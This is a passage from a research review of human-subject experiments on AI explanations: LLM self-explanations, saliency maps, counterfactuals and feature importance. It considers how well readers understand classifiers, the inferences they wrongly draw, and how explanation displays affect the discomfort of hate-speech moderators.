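In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 100 predictions for each of seven types of alteration, and treating the predictions as independent, this 2-point rise is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6 points. Yet the participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, which suggests that they thought the explanations were more informative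 than they were.

Hong and Roth made four of the seven types of alteration in controlled ways. They replaced a term with a related one, changed a quantifier (such as "all" to "some"), added background facts, or contradicted an assumption in the question. For the other three, language models rewrote the questions more freely.

| Alteration | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
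|---|---|---|
| Changed quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Contradicted assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by language models (average of three) | 53% | 53% |

The type of edit changed participants' accuracy by up to 46 points, while the explanations changed it by at most 6. When the new question contradicted an assumption, participants did worse than chance. A researcher could therefore make people look good or bad at predicting a model just by choosing different edits. Studies that used different edits can't be compared on accuracy alone, and a test for moderators should use the kinds of variation that occur in real posts.

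The participants also wrote down how they reached their predictions. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that people could apply directly to the new question, but misled them when they contained a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. A moderation note such as "this post demeans a nationality" gives readers a useful criterion, provided the classifier really applies it.

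Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models in place of people. The explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 31 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. On the items that people also answered, the language model's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so a language model is a poor substitute for a human reader in this kind of test. The language models could also abstain, so an explanation that led them to answer could raise their score, which probably accounts for part of the difference in gains.

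That limits what a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), can show about people. The paper compared feature attributions, the information behind a saliency map, with reasons written by the model itself. It turned each attribution into a sentence naming the most influential word or sentence in the input, so that both kinds of explanation had the same format. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, acting as the reader, then predicted each model's answer to another question on the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table gives the average gains across the three models.

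| Explanation | Gain in exact predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and its top word | 8.6 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 2.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 |

Naming the most influential word, the closest of these explanations to a saliency map, did not help. Naming a whole sentence helped much more than giving a reason that the model wrote after answering. More fluent wording did not make the attributions more useful.

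Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was not specific to the model that produced it. When GPT-5-mini read the Llama model's reasoning, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points, but its predictions of the other two models' answers also improved, by 18.2 points on average. So about three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage and the questions that helped predict any of the models. The follow-up questions were chosen at random, without balancing those the model got right against those it got wrong, so a reader who finds the right answer will often match a competent model.

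If people respond as GPT-5-mini did, a platform should mark the most influential sentence in a long post rather than scattered words. That option doesn't exist for a one-sentence post like the one about Marovians. Neither paper tested counterfactuals as explanations.

### House prices and loans

The direct comparisons between counterfactuals and feature importance, the tabular equivalent of a saliency map, use tables of data about houses and borrowers. These results may not carry over to text. A table has a fixed set of named features, most of them numbers, so its counterfactuals are easier to read than edited sentences and are never ungrammatical.

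In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to four groups. The first saw no explanations, and the second saw feature importance scores from SHAP. The third saw a point counterfactual, which gives one set of changes that would lower the AI's predicted price by €50,000. The fourth saw an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature, such as living area, instead of a single number.

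In the first block, participants saw 20 houses with the AI's predictions and explanations, and estimated the true prices. The interval group's errors were significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations, by 0.16 standard deviations. The reductions for point counterfactuals (0.12, p = 0.079) and feature importance (0.10, p = 0.163) were not significant.

The results do not support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations for understanding the model. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, and the gap between intervals and points was only 0.04 standard deviations. The first block also did not test understanding, because the AI's prediction was on the screen and participants could usually reduce their errors just by moving their estimates closer to it. The interval group may have done this. In a later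 block, where participants chose between their own estimate and the AI's, that group chose the AI's significantly more often than the group without explanations, at least when all the facts about the house were visible.

The second block tested understanding by showing participants 20 new houses, without predictions or explanations, and asking them to estimate what the AI would predict for each. The four groups did not differ significantly. This was the largest of these experiments to test people on the AI's own predictions, and neither feature importance nor either kind of counterfactual made a detectable difference. The test may have missed a small effect. The session took about 25 minutes, the basic payment was £1.50, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have put in much effort.

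Other experiments have been more favourable to both kinds of explanation. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues cite one by Wang and Yin on predicting whether offenders would reoffend, another task with tabular data. Feature importance and point counterfactuals improved people's understanding by similar amounts. Like Röber and colleagues' experiment, though, it gives no reason to prefer one to the other for understanding.

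In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 participants decide on loan applications, each with one of six kinds of assistance. Those who saw counterfactuals rated the explanation significantly harder to understand than those who saw feature importance (p = 0.015). The study did not ask participants to predict the AI's decisions, so this result shows only how easy the explanations felt.

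The counterfactual display also gave participants much more to take in. It showed three altered versions of an application with 11 attributes, with the changed values highlighted, while feature importance was a single bar chart. The counterfactual display might have felt easier with only one altered version. One participant wrote that there were many changes to follow, but that going through the scenarios showed which attributes mattered most.

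People can benefit from an explanation even when they find it harder. Participants given counterfactuals made more accurate loan decisions than those without any AI assistance. The p-value was 0.015, which missed the 0.01 threshold Cau and Spano had set, although they state in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy.

### One counterfactual or a whole range

VanNostrand and colleagues found a much larger advantage for ranges than Röber and colleagues did. Their analysis covered 252 people who played the part of rejected loan applicants. Half saw a point counterfactual, such as an income of $854, and the others saw a region, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. A region gives a range for every feature, and the system is guaranteed to approve any application that falls within all of them. People who saw regions answered an average of 9.24 out of 12 questions correctly, compared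 with 5.46 for people who saw points.

Much of that difference comes from the questions. Participants chose which change was most likely to get an application approved, predicted the decision on an altered application, and picked the feature for which a small change was most likely to lead to a rejection. The explanation stayed on the screen throughout, so someone who saw the income range could tell that an income of $900 would be acceptable if everything else also fitted, while someone who saw only the figure of $854 had to guess. The experiment therefore shows that people can read and use a range, which matters to anyone seeking recourse, but not that they learned how the system would treat a different applicant. It also had no group without explanations and none with feature importance.

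Participants' descriptions of their reasoning are more informative about single counterfactuals. Of the 125 people who saw these points, 45 said they judged applications by how close they were to the counterfactual. This method can fail badly because a very similar application may be on the wrong side of the boundary while a quite different one is safely on the right side. Of the 127 people who saw regions, only 14 reasoned this way, and 59 checked whether the values fell within the ranges.

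People in the region group also felt that they understood the system better, and across both groups combined, people who felt they understood it better tended to score higher. This correlation does not necessarily contradict Hase and Bansal's finding about ratings. The region group was higher on both measures, so the correlation could arise even if nobody in either group could judge their own understanding.

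Showing several point counterfactuals is a compromise between showing one point and showing a region. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues (2023), also on loans, in which people who saw several counterfactuals understood the system better than people who saw one, both on a test and by their own account. Cau and Spano's study, which showed three at once, suggests that several are harder to use. They did not test a display with only one, so how much harder is unknown.

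### What a range would mean for text

There is no range of words between "Marovians" and "Tourists" in the way that there is a range of incomes between $412 and $1,013. For the toy classifier that flagged "Idiots go home", though, it is possible to work out an equivalent. Without "idiots", the post scores −1.0 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.1. If a word with weight w takes its place, the classifier no longer flags the post when

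0.1 + w ≤ 0, or w ≤ −0.1

The region therefore contains every word with a weight of −0.1 or less. This includes "people" (−0.3) but not a blank space (0), so deleting "idiots" was not enough.

If "go" can change as well, the weights of the two replacement words must add up to 0.1 or less. A strongly negative word in one position then allows a positive word in the other. Separate lists of acceptable words for each position would either miss some of these combinations or include pairs that fail.

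A neural network has no fixed weight for each word, but a program can test a single position by trying every word in the vocabulary. With 30,000 words, this takes 30,000 runs of the classifier for one position and 900 million for two. Even the complete list for one position would be too long to read, so someone would have to summarise it, perhaps as "most words for groups of people, but not nationalities". The summary loses the guarantee that made regions useful for loans unless it is true of every word it covers.

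A more practical version would show a few edits chosen to rule out the reader's likely misunderstandings. Some should leave the label unchanged, so that the reader sees examples on both sides of the classifier's decision boundary. For the invented post about Marovians, the display might look like this (Tavians are another invented nationality).

| Edited post | Label |
|---|---|
| Tourists ruin every park they visit | Not hateful |
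| Teenagers ruin every park they visit | Not hateful |
| Tavians ruin every park they visit | Hateful |
| Marovians love every park they visit | Hateful |

A reader who saw only the first edit might reasonably conclude that the classifier flags accusations against a nationality. The fourth edit shows that it flags the post even without the accusation, and the third suggests that the problem is not limited to one name. A reader who saw all four would have good grounds to predict that the classifier will flag "Marovians opened a bakery on our street", which she could not have predicted with any confidence from the first edit alone.

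It is unclear whether real readers would draw these conclusions. Röber and colleagues list sets of several counterfactuals among the formats that researchers should test next, but they had tabular data in mind. Readers would also find it harder to judge closeness in text. $900 is clearly nearer to $854 than $2,000 is, but it is not obvious whether "cyclists" is nearer to "tourists" or to "Tavians" for a classifier, so the choice of edits would matter more.

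A platform could spare moderators from reading four more versions of an unpleasant post by showing the post once, with the alternative words listed above the word they replace and coloured by the label each one produces. This would work for edits to a single word, but not for edits that change the sentence's structure.

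## What readers wrongly infer from highlights and edits

A reader can understand everything an explanation shows and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. A moderator who sees that "Marovians" is the darkest word on a saliency map may conclude that the post would have passed without it. Another, who sees "Marovians" replaced with "Tourists", may conclude that "Marovians" carried the most weight. Both conclusions could be right, but neither display is enough to establish the conclusion drawn from it.

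*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people make mistakes of this kind. It distinguishes the information an explanation gives from related information it leaves unspecified. A feature importance chart shows how much a model relies on each feature, but not whether a higher value of that feature pushes the prediction up or down. A counterfactual shows that a certain change to the input would change the result, but not how important the changed features are.

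The study used tables of health data, not text. Its 200 participants, all in the United Kingdom and mostly with little or no knowledge of machine learning, read about a home health system that predicted the risk of chronic disease from seven measurements. Each person saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of feature importance; a counterfactual, such as that a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29 would have meant low risk; a decision surface, which charts how the prediction changes as two features vary; and the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree. The models were simple enough for every explanation to describe them exactly, so an unfaithful explanation could not have caused the mistakes.

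For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement could be judged true or false from the explanation, while the right answer for the other was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Example of a statement it settles | Right | Example of a statement it leaves open | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Glucose is the most important factor | 68% | Raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk | about 20% |
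| Counterfactual | Changing BMI alone would be enough | 53% | BMI and glucose are the most influential factors | 39% |
| Decision surface | Raising glucose alone would change the result | 85% | BMI and glucose are the most influential factors | about 24% |
| The model itself | Lowering glucose and BMI would lower the risk | 50% | Raising blood pressure and BMI would lower the risk | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues published. Feature importance was easier to understand than counterfactuals, but people also drew more unsupported inferences from it. Those who drew such inferences were significantly more confident than those who realised that they could not infer the answer. With counterfactuals, the difference in confidence was not significant. People who did well on the settled statements did not do significantly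 better on the open ones.

The percentages for the two explanations are not fully comparable, because the counterfactual statement took more reasoning to judge. Participants could read the most important factor straight off the bar chart. But to see that changing BMI alone was not enough, they had to reason that the counterfactual was the smallest change that worked, so both of its parts must be necessary. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the statements may differ in difficulty, but they think this hardly affected the results.

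Someone who is confused would also naturally answer "cannot infer". Participants rated counterfactuals 0.4 points harder to understand than feature importance on a seven-point scale, so some of the 39 per cent may have been confused rather than careful. And a person who knows that excess weight raises the risk of diabetes could have agreed with the statement about BMI without misreading the chart.

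The bar chart also differs from a saliency map in that it described the model as a whole, without showing direction. LIME's two colours would prevent this mistake, but shades of a single colour would not. It seems safe to conclude that people rarely notice what an explanation leaves open. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, and only people shown counterfactuals did better.

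### How important a coloured word looks

Readers of highlighted text can also misjudge how much each word counted, even though the highlights show this directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word in some shade of red. After each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. The shades were random, so that every kind of word appeared in every shade.

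No shade of red has a correct rating on a scale of 1 to 7. Schuff and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings to test whether anything besides colour affected them. Colour had by far the strongest effect, but several things that should have been irrelevant also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise was probably because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Words in longer sentences received lower ratings. Ratings also rose gradually over the session and had not levelled off after 150 sentences.

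Participants gave higher ratings to words with a strong emotional tone than to neutral words in the same shade. Schuff and colleagues think participants were partly answering an easier question, about which words they themselves would have used to judge the review. The comments support this. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

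Saliency maps are useful for finding faults mainly because they can show that a classifier relies on something absurd, so a developer who discounts absurd highlights will miss those faults. A moderator might similarly discount a darkly highlighted "they" in the post about Marovians and assume that "ruin" mattered more.

A second experiment, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking system, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and the order of the sentences. It also found effects of capital letters, grammatical role and position in the sentence. On the statistical model's underlying scale, a capital first letter added 0.41 to a word's rating and full capitals added 1.91, though the second estimate is very imprecise (standard error 0.96). If the effect of capitals holds for English, it matters for social media, where people often write insults in capitals.

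A third experiment, with 60 people, replaced the random shades with real scores from Integrated Gradients, and the effect of word length remained. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, then repeated the test on Wikipedia sentences. They showed random shades to 64 people and SHAP values to 36. The table shows which features had a significant effect in each experiment. The Wikipedia column gives the results for random shades.

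| Feature | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, real scores | Wikipedia, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of sentences in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank of the word's shade in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
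| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No |
| Emotional tone | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |

Apart from colour, only word length affected how important words looked to readers in every experiment, and its effect was much smaller. In the first experiment the F statistic, which rises with the strength of the evidence for an effect, was 729 for colour and 4.2 for word length. On Wikipedia the figures were 581 and 16.4. Readers are therefore unlikely to mistake a pale word for a dark one because of its length. But a four-letter slur will tend to look less important than an eight-letter word of the same shade.

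### Neighbouring words

The Wikipedia experiments also tested whether the colour of one word affects how important the word next to it seems. In "New York", a dark "New" might make a paler "York" seem more important. Jacovi and colleagues found this effect, which they call assimilation, when the two words formed a common phrase and the rated word came second. When the words were unrelated, a dark neighbour made the rated word seem less important, an effect they call contrast.

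The evidence for these particular patterns is weak. With random shades, the three significant effects had p-values of 0.002, 0.038 and 0.049. With SHAP values, neighbours within a phrase still had an effect, but it came from the word on the right instead of the left, and it was sometimes assimilation and sometimes contrast. Neighbouring colours fairly clearly matter, but these results can't be used to predict how a given post will look to a reader.

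Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep scoring single words. Insults are often phrases. In "Idiots go home", a reader probably takes "go home" as a unit and may not notice how much more "home" counts than "go". Colouring the whole phrase would avoid this problem, but the reader would no longer see which of the two words counted.

### Correcting the colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third experiment. The simpler one replaced the colours with a small bar chart above the text. Every word had a bar of the same width, however long the word was, and readers could compare the bar's height with a fixed top and bottom. This removed the effect of word length.

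The other remedy was to adjust the colours. The statistical model from the first experiment predicts which words readers will overrate or underrate, so a program can lighten the words likely to be overrated and darken those likely to be underrated, in small steps, until the predicted errors shrink. The adjusted colours removed the drift in ratings over the session, but they replaced the original effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting.

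Neither remedy removed most of the other effects. The bars did not stop people from judging words relative to the rest of the sentence, although Schuff and colleagues had expected them to. Adjusted colours also no longer match the classifier's scores, so anyone who compares two posts closely could be misled in a new way. Bars are the better option for developers, who have time to study them. Moderators who use bars lose the main practical advantage of a saliency map, which is seeing the marks and the words together.

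These experiments asked participants to rate the highlights, not to use them. Biases of this size may make little difference to a moderator, who has to read the post anyway.

### Words that count for reasons readers can't guess

Readers may correctly see that a word influenced a classifier's prediction but not understand why. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied classifiers that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. "Problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" predicts a negative one because people mostly mention fit when a product doesn't fit.

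Qu and colleagues distinguish real patterns, which also hold in new reviews, from flukes of the training data. A reader who sees an odd highlight can't tell which it reflects. A reader who mistakes a real pattern for a fluke will distrust a sound classifier, and one who assumes there is a good reason for the highlight may invent that reason.

To find suitable words, the researchers took those with the largest weights in their classifiers and had a language model, BART, estimate which sentiment each word would suggest to a person. Its estimates correlated very closely with people's own judgements (0.91). They then gave 300 participants four puzzling words each and asked which kind of review each word predicted, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Fifty people worked without help, and the other 250 saw one of five displays, built from these three tools:

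- a pie chart of how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many negative
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- common phrases containing the word, sorted by sentiment, with a few reviews for each

Without help, participants chose the right sentiment half the time, and only 25 per cent both chose correctly and accepted the word as strong evidence. Guessing would produce the same results. The pie chart significantly improved both results, but participants found it no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no help. They could see that "problems" was positive, but not why. Reviews alone did not significantly improve their choice of sentiment, perhaps because equal numbers of positive and negative reviews don't show which is more common. Combining the pie chart with either phrases or reviews produced the best results and also improved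 participants' opinion of the system, but not their confidence in their own answers.

A hate speech classifier could have the same problem. Suppose it darkens "park" in the post about Marovians. The moderator would learn much more from a note that most training posts containing "park" were hateful, with two or three typical phrases, than from the colour alone. She might discover that those hateful posts all came from one campaign about a single park, which would make the word poor evidence. But Qu and colleagues worked with classifiers that give each word a fixed weight. In a neural network, the influence of "park" depends on the rest of the post, so a summary of the training data might not explain the highlight.

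### What readers may take from an edit

Readers can make different mistakes with counterfactuals. The most obvious is to assume that the edited word is the most important one. In "Idiots go home", for example, replacing only "go" flipped the label, even though "go" had the palest highlight on the saliency map.

Xuan and colleagues tested for this mistake by asking participants to judge the statement that BMI and glucose, the two features in the counterfactual, were the most influential of the seven. The correct answer was "cannot infer", which 39 per cent chose. The other 61 per cent thought the counterfactual showed the statement to be true or false. The researchers suggest showing a chart of feature importance next to the counterfactual so that readers don't have to guess, although they did not test this. The chart would supply the missing information, but it is also the type of explanation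 that their participants over-interpreted most.

Their results also suggest a second mistake, thinking that part of an edit would be enough. Some participants saw a counterfactual that changed both BMI and glucose, and had to judge whether changing BMI alone would produce the better result. Only about half of the answers to the settled statements were right, whether the statement was true or false. With text, someone who learns that a post would pass without "idiots" and "go" might delete only "idiots" and find that the classifier still flags it.

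Readers may also take the one edit they see for the only one that works. A user whose post about Marovians was removed might conclude that he has to write about tourists, although the classifier would also have accepted a post about teenagers. A moderator might conclude that the name alone caused the flag, when a different edit could have cleared the post without changing the name. Xuan and colleagues did not ask about this mistake. In VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, some loan applicants did something similar when they judged applications by how close they were to a single counterfactual. Showing several edits is the natural remedy. Bove and colleagues found that several counterfactuals improved understanding, but they did not measure this mistake directly.

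In content moderation, the most harmful mistake is probably to assume that a text is acceptable because it is no longer flagged. The counterfactual "People go home" sends much the same message as the original to the people being told to leave, but the toy classifier gives it a 0.45 probability of being hateful, just under the 0.5 threshold. The edit barely changed the probability, but the reader sees only the label, which went from "hateful" to "not hateful".

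Xuan and colleagues did not test this mistake either, and their health data had no real equivalent of it. Nguyen and colleagues offered it as a possible reason for the higher stereotype scores in their counterfactual group, but did not check whether participants thought the edited tweets were acceptable. Researchers could check by asking two groups whether an edited post breaks the platform's rules, showing it to one group as a counterfactual with its new label and to the other alone as an ordinary post. If the first group were more lenient, the label would be influencing their judgement.

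A platform could reduce the risk by writing "The classifier would not flag this version" instead of the less accurate "not hateful". It could also give the probability, to show how narrowly the edited post passed.

### Whether automatic scores match readers' ratings

Researchers usually compare methods of generating counterfactuals by computing scores, such as the size of the edit, because asking people is slow and expensive. This makes sense only if the scores reflect what readers value. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven common scores with the opinions of 167 people.

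Researchers generated 85 counterfactuals from data tables on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. About 24 people rated each one for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The five ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality score. The automatic scores included the number of features changed, the size of the change and how closely the altered case resembled real ones.

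Of the seven automatic scores, only the trust score correlated significantly with people's ratings across all 85 counterfactuals. The trust score is high when the altered case lies much closer to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, and the other six were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, measures of edit size correlated with some of the ratings at between −0.38 and −0.64, and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred smaller changes. For obesity, several scores had positive correlations of up to 0.52, which they interpret as a preference for richer explanations. For heart disease, they found nothing significant. These preferences may be the reverse of what they report, because 1 was the best rating on their scale and 4 the worst. A negative correlation would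 then mean that people preferred larger changes, unless the researchers reversed the ratings first, which they do not mention. The overall correlations are weak in either case.

Combining the automatic scores did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five types of statistical model and measured success by R². An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value means worse predictions than that. The best type of model averaged −0.47. Even in their illustrative example, which predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination reached only 0.33.

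With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. Individual participants also often disagreed about the same counterfactual, and no score can predict that noise in the ratings. Some of the scores may therefore be moderately useful, but the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to use them in place of readers. The same doubt applies to edit size and perplexity, the usual scores for edited text, which this study did not test on text. It does not apply to validity, because whether the label flips is a fact about the classifier and does not depend on readers' opinions.

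### What makes people satisfied with a counterfactual

Readers' own ratings of an explanation's other qualities predict their satisfaction much better. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed 196 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals, again based on tabular data. In one, a 31-year-old divorced woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated each counterfactual on satisfaction and seven other qualities. The figures below show the change in predicted satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 6, when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same.

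| Quality | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Trust (the change would bring about the result) | +0.36 |
| Feasibility (the change is realistic) | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.17 |
| Complexity | +0.08 |
| Consistency | +0.07 |
| Fairness | +0.02 |
| Understandability | −0.07 |

Together the seven ratings accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, or 58 per cent without trust and feasibility. But the same people gave all the ratings at the same time, and someone who likes an explanation will tend to rate it highly on everything. The ratings were strongly correlated, so the table does not prove that making a counterfactual more feasible would make people more satisfied. The odd negative figure for understandability probably also reflects this overlap between ratings rather than a dislike of clear wording.

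The result for complexity is misleading for another reason. Participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal, and a straight line cannot represent a quality that is best in the middle. Domnich and colleagues conclude that extra complexity need not reduce satisfaction, but their charts show low satisfaction most often at the two extremes.

Feasibility would mean something different for a post, because a user can type any word. A feasible edit would be one that still lets him say what he wanted to say. "Tourists ruin every park they visit" would not be feasible for someone who wants to complain about Marovians. Feasibility matters less to a moderator, who isn't going to rewrite the post.

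The importance of trust is more worrying, because participants rated whether they believed the edit would change the label, not whether it did. A fluent, reasonable edit that fails to change the label could satisfy readers as much as one that succeeds, and they would find out only when the classifier flagged the new version too.

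## Whether an explanation eases or adds to discomfort

A moderator may like an explanation and still feel worse at the end of her shift, because most of the distress comes from the posts themselves. An explanation can change how much of a post she takes in, and it can also add hateful text to her screen. Researchers have measured the overall effect on mood but not these separate influences, so it helps to consider each one alone.

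### Routes from an explanation to a feeling

Saliency maps may let readers skim past the insult, as Nguyen and colleagues suggested, whereas counterfactuals make them read nearly the same sentence twice.

Highlighting could also add to readers' discomfort. A reader might pass quickly over a slur in the middle of a long post, but not if it is the most darkly highlighted word. Counterfactual displays that mark the changed words, as Nguyen and colleagues' did, have the same drawback because the changed word is often the slur.

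A counterfactual also gives the reader a second text, which may be insulting too if the edit only just flips the label. But this text is usually milder than the original, so someone who reads "Tourists ruin every park they visit" last may come away with less of the hostility towards Marovians.

Readers who belong to the group a post attacks may also feel that the post is about them. A saliency map that darkens "Marovians" makes a Marovian moderator's nationality the most prominent part of the display. A counterfactual removes the name from the second version, which might relieve her, but comparing the two versions also reminds her that the post singles out people like her.

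| Route | Discomfort with a saliency map | Discomfort with a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Skimming the sentence | Lower | Higher, since comparison takes full reading |
| Attention to the worst words | Higher | Higher, if the display marks the changed words |
| A second hateful text | No change | Higher |
| Milder wording | No change | Lower |
| Feeling like the target | Higher for the targeted group | Higher or lower for the targeted group |

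In the 2023 experiment, readers who saw saliency explanations felt less discomfort than those who saw no explanation. If highlighting mainly made slurs harder to ignore, they should have felt more.

The counterfactual group read two versions of every tweet but felt no worse than the group that read one. Either a second, very similar text adds little discomfort, or its milder wording offset the discomfort of reading more.

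People with saliency maps spent longer on the task than people with no explanation, which is some evidence against the skimming account. They may have spent more time on the map and less on the tweet, but the researchers recorded only the total time.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that data influence explanations would cause Asian readers even more discomfort. These explanations show the training examples that most affected a verdict, and many of the examples for a post flagged as hateful would be hateful too. The same worry applies to any display that illustrates a puzzling highlight with typical training posts. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that a general list of words likely to trigger the classifier might reduce the time moderators spend with hateful tweets.

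### HateBuffer

Park and colleagues directly tested milder wording and hidden targets. Their system, HateBuffer, alters posts in some of the ways a counterfactual does, though it doesn't explain a classifier's decision.

They asked 80 people, with an average age of 24, to moderate 100 Korean comments for a fictional news site. Half the comments were hateful. Eleven participants had moderated an online community before. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20:

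- The control group read the comments as written, with the target shaded grey and the insult underlined.
- The anonymizing group saw a grey block in place of the target.
- The paraphrasing group saw the target, but read a softer version of the insult written by the language model GPT-4o. In a comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", for example, the word became "embarrassing moment".
- The revealing group saw both changes and could click to see the original words.

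The harmless comments had similar markings and changes, so participants could not spot hate speech from the formatting alone. They rated the severity of each comment from 1 to 5 and answered questionnaires about their feelings and fatigue before and after the task. A lower score on the feelings scale or a higher score on the fatigue scale is worse.

| Group | Severity of hateful comments | Feelings, before and after | Fatigue, before and after | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
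|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.94 | 12.0, 2.0 | 2.6, 9.1 | 0.79 | 18.1 |
| Anonymizing | 3.56 | 10.7, 2.7 | 2.3, 6.2 | 0.75 | 18.1 |
| Paraphrasing | 3.66 | 10.4, 0.2 | 2.8, 8.4 | 0.80 | 26.1 |
| Revealing | 3.58 | 10.4, −0.3 | 3.8, 10.5 | 0.79 | 25.2 |

All three HateBuffer groups rated the hateful comments as significantly less severe than the control group did, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in their feelings and fatigue after the task. All the groups felt much worse afterward, with scores dropping 8 to 11 points on a scale from −24 to +24. Part of the drop may come from a one-minute meditation video that participants watched before the first questionnaire, which probably raised their starting scores.

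The severity ratings are weaker evidence of protection than they appear, because participants were rating words that were in fact milder. A reader can recognise that a comment is less offensive and still feel just as bad after reading a hundred like it.

The researchers interviewed half of the participants, who spoke more warmly of the system than their mood scores would suggest. Several described it as a buffer. Some said that the softened comments hardly offended them, and others liked having time to prepare before revealing the original. One woman thought that comments attacking her gender would hurt more if she could see the target. By contrast, a member of the control group began to wonder whether some baseball players really had done something wrong, because so many comments said so.

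In the final questionnaire, 75 per cent of the paraphrasing group agreed that the softer wording had helped to protect their mental well-being. In the anonymizing group, 45 per cent said the same about hiding the targets. In the revealing group, only 30 per cent said so about the button that revealed the target, and 35 per cent about the button that revealed the insult.

### Why milder comments didn't improve mood

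Park and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap between the interviews and the scores. Participants may have spent too long with the comments, tired themselves by guessing what lay behind the changes, or had too short a session for any protection to show.

The extra time is a plausible reason in the paraphrasing group, whose members rated the comments 0.3 points less severe but took 44 per cent longer over them. The guessing is also plausible, since readers who work out an insult for themselves have hardly avoided it. One participant said that anyone could work out the insult behind "a person with foggy mind", and another often imagined the worst case and deleted the comment.

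The anonymizing group took no longer than the control group. Its feelings scores also fell least, by about 8 points against 10 or 11 in the other groups, and its fatigue rose least, but these differences could easily be chance. If any part of HateBuffer helps, it is most likely hiding the target, because that removes something unpleasant without adding much to read. Hiding the target would also be the part most relevant to readers who feel targeted, but Park and colleagues do not break the scores down by whether participants belonged to the targeted groups.

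The experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. With 20 people per group, two groups' final scores on the feelings scale would have to differ by about 4.5 points to be statistically significant, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. An effect as large as the one Nguyen and colleagues found for saliency maps (d = 0.31) would have reached significance about one time in seven. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the full system compared with the control condition runs from about 6.5 points worse to 2 points better. A large immediate benefit from the full system is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

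The control condition may also have hidden a benefit. Its shading and underlining resembled a saliency map, although people had chosen the words. If highlights make hateful text easier to bear, the control group was already getting some relief, and HateBuffer had to provide more to show a benefit. A fifth group reading comments without highlights would have shown whether highlights had this effect.

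### How far a paraphrase resembles a counterfactual

For the invented post, HateBuffer might show "Marovians are hard on every park they visit". The counterfactual is "Tourists ruin every park they visit". Both change only a few words and are milder than the original.

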